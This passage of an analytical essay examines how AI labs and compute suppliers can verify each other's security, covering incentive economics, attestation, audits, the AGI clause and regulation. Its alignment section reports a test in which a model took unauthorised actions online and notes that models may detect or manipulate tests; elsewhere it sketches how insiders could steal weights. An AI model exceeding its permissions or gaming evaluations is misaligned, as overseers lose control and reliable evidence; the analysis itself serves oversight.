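| 50% | 2 months | Nothing |

In the last row, honest and dishonest providers look guilty equally often, so a provider gains nothing by being honest.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984. In their model, the members of a cartel can't see how much the others produce, so a low price might mean that someone has cheated or just that demand is weak. The members respond to low prices with a price war, then cooperate again after a fixed time. Nobody in the model cheats, but price wars still happen when demand is weak, because cheating would be profitable without them.

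A lab could likewise respond to an alarm with a limited penalty, such as withholding orders worth $20 million in profit to the provider before resuming normal business. If cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 50%, it costs the provider an average of $9 million in added penalties. That exceeds the $3 million the provider would save by breaking the two-person rule, so the penalty is enough to protect the rule. An honest provider would suffer the penalty about once every 20 months because of false alarms, but it would keep its customer.

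A $20 million penalty would not deter a theft worth $500 million. When a theft would be worth that much, the lab needs evidence that distinguishes thefts from backups, and it can often get some by asking the provider. An innocent provider might be able to show the backup schedule within an hour, but the lab is less likely to get it after cancelling its order.

### Paying for what the lab can measure

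A lab that can't measure everything it wants may be tempted to pay for the parts it can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks according to what each brings them, but the employer can measure only some of the tasks well. If the employer offers a larger bonus for a measured task, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

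Suppose a supplier's security team works 100 hours a week for a lab. It answers the lab's requests, which the lab can time, and searches for unnoticed intruders, which the lab can't measure. Let the protection of the lab's model weights be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, so that neither task is any use alone. If the team splits its time equally, protection is √(50 × 50) = 50. The lab then offers a bonus for quick answers. The team increases its hours to 120 and answers faster, but it spends 100 hours on requests and 20 on searching, so protection falls to √(100 × 20), or about 45.

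Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed payment can be better than any bonus when an important task is impossible to measure, as long as the worker will do some of that task without extra pay, for example out of professional pride. They also suggested putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A supplier could pay bonuses to the staff who answer requests and fixed salaries to those who search for intruders.

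The problem arises when the tasks compete for the same time, but some security work makes other security work easier. If the team has to keep complete logs to answer requests quickly, the same logs will help it find intruders, so a bonus for quick answers could improve both.

An auditor can also count security staff but can't easily judge how alert they are. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. If a lab required the same percentage from a supplier, the supplier could meet it partly by changing job titles.

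Companies may also avoid measurements that would cost them money. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached certain capability thresholds would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company argued this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A supplier would create the same problem if it charged more to host models that the lab itself had classified as dangerous.

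### Security as a credence good

A driver can tell that a repaired car works again but often can't tell whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox. Economists call a product or service a credence good if the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge this even after buying it. A lab buying security is in a similar position. The supplier may recommend expensive separate machines, and if nobody steals the weights, the lab won't know whether it needed those machines.

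Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested what makes such markets work in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), an experiment with 936 participants. Each customer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both. The seller set a price for each treatment, and the customer decided whether to trade. A customer whose problem was solved received 10 points, less the price. Trading lasted 16 rounds.

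The experimenters varied the rules. Under "liability", sellers had to solve the customer's problem. Under "verifiability", they could charge only for the treatment they had provided, although the customer still didn't know which treatment was necessary. Other versions let customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds or choose between competing sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough on its own. With verifiability, a seller could charge 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, making a profit of 4 points on either. The seller would then have no reason to give the wrong treatment, and customers could work this out from the prices.

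In the experiment, liability greatly improved the results, but verifiability had little effect. Without liability or competition, customers traded only about half the time, and more than half of those with major problems received the cheap treatment. With liability, they traded about four-fifths of the time. Under verifiability, many sellers did not choose prices that would have kept them honest. At prices of 6 and 8, for example, a seller earns 4 points from the cheap treatment but 2 from the expensive one. These prices divide the gains from each correct treatment equally, which seems fair, but the seller earns more by giving too little.

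Reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable. Reputation may help labs even less, because customers in the experiment learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, while a lab may never learn that its supplier's security has failed.

Like verifiability in the experiment, a supplier's records of completed security checks let a lab confirm that it got the checks it paid for, but not that those checks were sufficient. Liability would be more useful, but it is weaker in practice than in the experiment, where it was enforced perfectly. A real lab has to prove a breach and usually faces a cap on damages. Unlike the participants, though, labs can pay an independent expert for a second opinion before buying.

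### Whether Anthropic's promise covered cloud executives

A public dispute in November 2025 showed how little outsiders can learn about a lab's security at its suppliers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic had promised protection against people it probably couldn't stop (Habryka, 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*).

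The dispute concerned the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic had committed to a set of safeguards called ASL-3, under which it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic described as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Before May, the exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

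Habryka pointed out that customers could use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many regions, so copies of the weights were probably in many of those companies' data centres. A senior executive could order a team to steal the weights. With the executive's support, the team could alter access logs or redirect traffic to another machine, and it would have almost unlimited physical access. Habryka believed a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He read Anthropic's policy as not excluding the three companies as attackers, so he thought Anthropic was probably breaking it.

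Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka accepted that publishing details might help an attacker but remained sceptical, since he had only Clinton's word. According to Habryka, Clinton later said briefly that the May change to the policy addressed his concerns.

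Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because the insiders the policy excludes could be people at other companies. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. He was mainly concerned about terrorists, and thought protection against most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain that threat. He admitted that his reading of "insider" might be unusual and said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

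Habryka estimated that a definition based on access to the machines would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, compared with the 50 to 100 he and others had expected. Karnofsky replied that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of those the definition covered, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. He later explained that he meant people with permission to access the weights themselves. This narrower definition excludes fewer people from the promise, but it also weakens Anthropic's defence. An executive who can enter the data centre but has no permission to access the weights would no longer be a sophisticated insider, so the promise might cover a theft by that executive.

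The wording supports Habryka more than Karnofsky. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd place to exclude the staff of Amazon or Google. It also promised to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. But the footnote describes insiders by their access rather than their employer, so Karnofsky's reading is still possible.

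The wording can't show whether a cloud company could actually steal the weights. Habryka and a commenter debated this, though neither could examine the machines that ran Claude. The commenter cited AWS's Nitro hardware, which is meant to prevent even AWS's own staff from reading customers' data. Habryka answered that someone with unlimited physical access to a machine can often defeat such protections.

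They also disagreed about motives. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He imagined a case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, the theft would be profitable even if getting caught cost Microsoft its entire value.

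The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that executives wouldn't treat such a theft as a business calculation, because it would be a serious crime and they could go to prison. His objection has some merit, since the executives would serve the sentence themselves while most of the gain went to shareholders. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions, apparently for a smaller gain. Prison also deters people only if they expect to be caught, so the threat weakens as *p* falls.

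Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but did not settle the dispute. In a risk report that month, Anthropic said its security programme aimed to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including those engaged in corporate espionage. It again excluded insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights, but did not say whether a supplier's employees could be insiders. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections and does not answer that question either.

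Anthropic's new policy includes stronger security mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends defences against even well-resourced attackers, but says that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet this recommendation without defending its weights against them. Regulators would then have to ensure that the companies complied.

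The security measures that Anthropic described in February make some thefts more likely to be detected. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the limit were 100 megabits a second, for example, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy two terabytes of weights, which would give monitoring staff time to notice. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to weights. These measures work best against someone who breaks in remotely or steals an employee's password, but may do less against a supplier's team that can physically open the machine and doesn't need to send anything over the network.

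### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Suppliers have a similar problem when they can't see what a customer is doing. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the reports were accurate, the unit was breaking Microsoft's terms, which did not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

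In May, Microsoft had announced that reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It had also warned that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. After the August reports raised a different question, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not read the unit's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, including details about the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's services. He acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information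 that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft controlled the service, so it could act once it had enough evidence to convince itself of a breach, without proving one in court. But it acted 50 days after the first report, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of publication. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its own services, but it could not prevent a customer from continuing the same work with another supplier.

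A faster response would also have been risky, because if Microsoft disabled services whenever a newspaper made an accusation, it would sometimes harm innocent customers, and others might leave for fear of the same treatment. Microsoft's employees were also protesting its work for the Israeli military, which gave it another reason to investigate. A supplier may respond less carefully to an accusation that nobody else is following.

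Journalists found out about Unit 8200 through people who knew about the project and were willing to talk. A compute supplier that relied on press reports to learn about a lab would depend on the same kind of luck. Very few people may know about a secret test at a lab, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

Labs may also not see how their own customers use their models. Anthropic said in its February risk report that it was not monitoring use of Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work that runs on AWS's clouds for secret information. All its users need security clearances, which reduces some risks. But if one of them misused the model, neither Anthropic's monitoring nor news reporting would be likely to reveal it.

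### Promises about a model's alignment

Microsoft could have settled much of the question about surveillance by reading the Israeli unit's files, but a supplier that read every file on a lab's machines still wouldn't know whether the lab's model was aligned. Researchers only partly understand how a model's weights produce its behaviour, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere.

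Anthropic says in its July policy that it can't guarantee it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In February it said that its investigations of strange behaviour would probably catch blatant misalignment but might miss subtler forms. A lab can therefore tell its supplier in good faith that a model is safe and still be wrong.

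A model's bad behaviour is easier to establish than its good behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A supplier could learn from this that the model sometimes exceeds its permissions. The supplier would have learned much less if the model had behaved well, because one good result doesn't show what the model would do in a different situation.

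An independent expert can judge whether a lab's argument supports its safety claim without establishing whether the claim is true. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR did not have to show that the risk was high to find this. A supplier with no AI researchers could use such a review to decide which questions to ask, though it would have to trust the reviewer instead of the lab.

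A supplier that suspends a lab after a bad test result discourages testing, much as a fine for every incident discourages reporting. A lab that skips the test can truthfully say it has found no problem. The supplier would therefore do better to require the test and penalise the lab only for skipping it or hiding the result.

Even then, the supplier would learn only what the test can measure, and a lab that wanted to pass could train its model on similar tests. The teacher and the test scores raised the same problem, but a model may also learn to recognise when someone is testing it. Musk formed his favourable view of Anthropic by talking to its senior staff. Such meetings can help a supplier judge whether people are honest and careful, but even people who are can still train a model with faults they haven't found.

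## Attestation, audits and regulation in place of trust

Suppliers and labs can check narrow facts about each other, such as how many chips a lab's job used or which program is running on the supplier's machines, even though the supplier can't check whether the lab's model is safe and the lab can't watch the supplier's staff. Contract terms can rely on these facts because an arbitrator can examine the evidence for them.

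### How a machine proves what it is running

Encryption protects a lab's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Whoever controls an ordinary machine can then read them. *Security Model*, from the language model developer Cohere, says that an infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory" unless the machine uses confidential computing. Confidential computing hardware encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, and is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading it.

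Before the lab sends the key to its weights, it needs to know that this protection is switched on. It finds out through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software and settings on the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with a company that specialises in AI security, sets out a design that works roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip at the factory, and publishes what others need to check the chip's signature.
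2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software. It runs each program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the program gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. The machine sends a signed report to a key server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights. The report contains the fingerprints, the security settings and a new public key that belongs to the protected program.
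4. The key server checks the signature and compares the report with the lab's list of approved programs and settings.
5. If everything matches, the server uses the program's public key to encrypt the key to the weights, and sends it. Only the protected program can open the message and decrypt the weights.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system built this way. Each message also carries a one-time number so that an attacker can't replay old messages. The table shows how a key server might respond in some invented cases.

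| What the machine is running | Does the report match the lab's list? | What the key server does |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program | Yes | Releases the key |
| The approved program plus one line that copies the weights elsewhere | No | Refuses |
| The approved program with debugging tools switched on | No | Refuses |
| An old program with a known flaw, which the lab forgot to take off its list | Yes | Releases the key, and an attacker can exploit the flaw |
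| The approved program with a model that deceives its testers | Yes | Releases the key |

Attestation proves the machine's configuration, but not that the model is safe or that the approved program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and the supplier both read the program's source code, build the program separately and compare the results. If the supplier built it alone, the lab couldn't rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights.

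Attestation lets the companies use contract terms they can check instead of a promise that nobody will copy the weights. The contract can forbid the provider to run the model on any machine that has not passed attestation, and can require a log of every key release. If the lab rents 380 machines and the log shows releases to 400, the provider has to explain the extra 20, and an arbitrator can read the same log.

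NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start the program. A compute supplier could therefore stop a dangerous workload without being able to read the lab's model.

### Who vouches for the hardware

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the company that signs it. *Confidential Inference Systems* compares three places to run the server that holds the key to a model's weights. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider has physical and network access to it and could use that access to decrypt the weights. The lab can instead run the server on its own machine, but this requires difficult engineering and a secure connection to the cloud. The third option is to run the server inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. A RAND report on securing model weights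 effectively requires this option for models that need protection from the most capable attackers.

The supplier may also have designed the hardware that signs the report. Amazon, for example, built the Nitro system that signs reports for machines in its own data centres. When a neocloud rents out Nvidia GPUs with Intel processors, Nvidia and Intel sign the reports, and the neocloud can't forge them without breaking the chipmakers' security. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that uses Intel's service to check the reports. So a lab may get more independent evidence from a small supplier it barely knows than from a large one that makes its own chips, although the large one probably has better guards.

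Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes a design in which a small program called a loader decrypts the model weights, passes them to the chips and accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the system can change without affecting the weights' security. But hardware for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, so Anthropic said it would still rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several users. The company described the work as early and did not commit to a product.

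People with physical access to a machine have defeated several protections of this kind, and NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats its system doesn't cover.

### The review of AWS Nitro

AWS promises that its staff cannot read customers' data on its Nitro machines. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design in late 2022, and NCC Group published its report in May 2023 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*).

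The review covered seven claims, which AWS vice president Anthony Liguori lists in a blog post (*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). Four concern access: employees cannot log in to the host, access encrypted storage or access encrypted network traffic, and administrative commands cannot reach customer content. Two more are that administrative commands always require authorisation and are always logged. The seventh is that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly. NCC Group found "no gaps" that would compromise these claims "as a matter of design".

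A sound design doesn't show that AWS built and runs every machine according to it. AWS also chose the claims and commissioned the review, which is now more than three years old. The review is still useful to a lab because, if the claims hold, a dishonest technician can't just log in and copy a model. Stealing one would require changing the signed software or attacking the hardware, which far fewer people can do.

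Nitro offers less protection against AWS's own management, because AWS signs the software. A senior executive with a loyal team, the case at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's security commitments, might be able to get a new version approved. A lab that discovered such a change could still sue under AWS's service terms. Nitro's protection comes with the machines, so the lab pays little for it.

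### Support in AI chips and what it costs

AI chips got these protections later than ordinary processors did. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered Nvidia's H100 chips in confidential mode for regular use. The H100 also did not encrypt its high-speed memory or the direct links between chips, which matter because a large model runs on many chips at once. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

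Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows AI work. They ran the same work with and without the protection on one machine with eight B200 chips. With the protection on, running a finished model was about 1–3% slower if the software was set up well and 30–40% slower if it was set up poorly. Training was 10–13% slower, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it.

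Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on running models for customers and $20 billion on training. At these rates, protection would cost $100–300 million for running models and $2.0–2.6 billion for training. If a theft would cost the lab $50 billion, as in the earlier example, protection for running models would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by 0.2–0.6 percentage points to pay for itself, and protection for training by 4–5.2 points. A lab might reasonably buy only the protection for running models, but a thief could then steal the weights during training instead.

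Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed the system was secure. They also tested only one machine. Frontier training connects thousands of machines, and they didn't measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between them.

### Proving that a safeguard is switched on

Attestation can also show that a cloud company reselling Claude has kept a safeguard on. If the approved software includes the safeguard, a machine without it produces a different fingerprint and receives no key. Anthropic has suggested a related measure, in which the loader would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests.

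Microsoft already does something similar for ordinary customers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A contract could require the reseller to serve Claude only from machines that match such a list. The main drawback is delay, because every urgent repair changes the fingerprint and the lab has to approve the repair before customers get it. A match also doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will catch every dangerous request, even when it is on.

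### What a supplier can learn about a lab's work

A supplier can find out quite a lot from its own records without reading any files. Suppose a job uses 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the job takes

10,000 × 5.2 million × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The pattern of use also helps identify training, which usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, whereas the work of serving customers rises and falls with the time of day.

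These records could support a promise to pause. A lab that wanted to defer its rent during a safety emergency could agree to run no job above a certain size on the supplier's machines until the pause ended. The supplier could check this from its meters, but it could not check the reason for the pause. A lab could also evade detection by splitting a large job among several suppliers. If five suppliers each handled a fifth of a job of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, each would see about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. Heim and colleagues count evasion among the problems researchers still have to solve.

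Usage records can't show whether a lab ran a particular safety test, but Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing eventually will. The machine could fingerprint both the model weights and the test program, then sign a report that links them to the result. The lab couldn't then test one model and release another. An arbitrator could check a contract term such as "We tested the model before release", though developers would first have to build and agree on the tools.

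### Location checks on chips

A chip with its own signing key can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sent the number, the round trip was at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer.

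A location check supports a promise to keep certain chips in a certain region. It would help a lab that leases chips and places them in other companies' buildings, and a chip maker whose buyers must not export its products. It costs little beyond a network of servers. But with a radius of 400 kilometres, it can't distinguish two neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't show who enters the room where the chips are kept.

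Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls inside its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" or backdoor would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that owners should choose which monitoring software to install. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location.

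The two positions are consistent, because a customer can decline the software and Nvidia says it can't use the software to control the chips. Reber's objection is also much stronger against a remote off switch than against a signed reply to a location check, which gives an attacker little to exploit. But a smuggler won't install an optional program. A lab or chip maker could partly close this gap with a contract that requires its partner to run the software and counts a week without reports as a breach.

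### Expert determination and the AGI clause

Labs and suppliers can't settle some important questions by checking logs, so they may agree to accept an expert's answer, which lawyers call expert determination. The expert usually decides one technical question, which is quicker than arbitrating the whole dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft chose this method to decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most contested question in their partnership.

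Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report that in 2023 the companies agreed to define AGI instead as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could apply that definition more easily, but because it measures profit, it could miss a very dangerous system that earns nothing.

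Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, according to TechRadar. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (Microsoft, 2025). These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Microsoft did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts.

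In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that the panel no longer exists.

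The expert panel lasted six months and never had a declaration to judge, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have renegotiated for other reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Still, the companies could have kept the panel, and they replaced it with two dates and a cap, which anyone can check.

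Expert determination is more promising for narrow questions. An expert could check the records and decide, perhaps within a day, whether an agent had connected to any machine outside the agreed test network, whereas deciding whether a model is dangerous would raise the same difficulty the AGI panel faces. Quick rulings on narrow questions would make a supplier's right to suspend a lab for safety reasons enforceable in practice. The companies would pay the expert's fee and accept that the answer might be wrong.

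### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can check duties that leave records, and is more likely to detect repeated violations than a single one. Suppose people opened a lab's servers 1,000 times in a year, and the supplier broke the two-person rule on 20 of those occasions. An auditor who examines 100 openings at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. If the supplier broke the rule only once, the chance is 10%, and a thief may need only one visit. An audit can therefore make "we always follow the two-person rule" an enforceable term, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that "nobody has ever been alone with your weights".

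The auditor needs access to confidential sites and records. The company under audit often pays the auditor, who may hesitate to report a serious failure if they want more work from that company. The lab and the supplier could choose the auditor jointly and share the cost, or fix the fee for several years in advance.

Auditing a lab's treatment of its models is harder, because much of the evidence is in daily decisions that never reach a formal report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs and committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a lab can see whether staff skipped a test or ignored a bad result, which a supplier could not learn from its meters.

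Both pledges are informal, and a lab under commercial pressure could narrow an evaluator's access without outsiders noticing. A supplier could ask for a contract term that keeps an evaluator in place with a stated level of access and requires the evaluator to tell the supplier about any incident that affects the supplier's machines. The evaluator could then help the supplier check whether the lab discloses dangerous tests as promised, but the lab would have to reveal its secrets to another group of insiders.

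Rival labs have the skills to examine each other and could in principle do so. But Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two labs' deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. It is easier for a lab to let in an evaluator that has no model of its own.

### What the law requires

Two companies can cancel any contract between them, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause, even if outsiders benefited from it. They can't cancel a law, but U.S. law requires little of cloud providers in this area. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on the Biden order that Trump later revoked and partly on an order from Trump's first term. Issues' *Closing the Remote Access Loop*,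 from spring 2026, says that cloud providers still have no binding duty to verify their customers.

As an example of what providers can miss, the article cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used AWS to rent Nvidia chips it could not legally buy. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips used through the cloud. It had passed the House of Representatives and was before the Senate when the article appeared.

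A customer-identification rule would add little to the relationship between Anthropic and Google, who know each other well, but it could protect them from people who steal their models. A thief would need many chips to run a frontier model at scale, and would find them harder to rent if every cloud provider had to verify its customers' identities. Providers would pay for the checks, and honest small customers would wait longer for an account.

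The EU's AI Act requires labs that develop the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Labs that sign the code's safety chapter have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine labs that break the Act.

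A lab that rents its machines can't meet this duty alone, because its suppliers own the infrastructure. It has to get matching promises from them, and it can tell a reluctant supplier that it needs those promises to comply with the law. Regulation can therefore help a lab obtain security terms that it lacked the bargaining power to get on its own. Illinois's legislation on frontier AI also places its audit duty on the developer, so a supplier benefits from the audit only if it can see the findings. A supplier with enough bargaining power could make access to the findings a condition of the contract.

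### The privacy objection

Checks on customers can become surveillance. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the US government might violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, if it forced cloud providers to hand over their customers' encrypted data. Customers who use encryption and confidential computing have a stronger Fourth Amendment claim because they have taken clear steps to keep their data private. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

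She objects to only some of the checks. She accepts that the government can probably require reports of objective measures, such as the computing power a customer used or the length of training. The 2024 proposal worried her because it also asked about a model's capabilities without explaining how a provider would establish them, and a provider might have had to look inside the customer's data to do so. The article in *Issues* makes a similar distinction when it defends identity checks. These show who the customer is rather than what the customer does, and banks have long carried them out.

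The constitutional argument applies only to the government, so a lab and its supplier can still agree by contract to closer inspection. But Lu warns that a court may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. A supplier that inspects a lab's workloads to protect its own network is less likely to be treated this way than one that inspects them only because an official asked.

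The lab can't consent to these checks as easily for its customers as for itself. Customers' medical questions and business plans pass through the same machines, and most customers have never read the contract between the lab and the supplier. Checks that rely on fingerprints, chip counts and door records avoid this problem because that data includes nothing customers wrote. When a supplier needs to read conversations, for example to investigate a hacker, the contract can limit its access to the accounts involved and require a record of who read the conversations.
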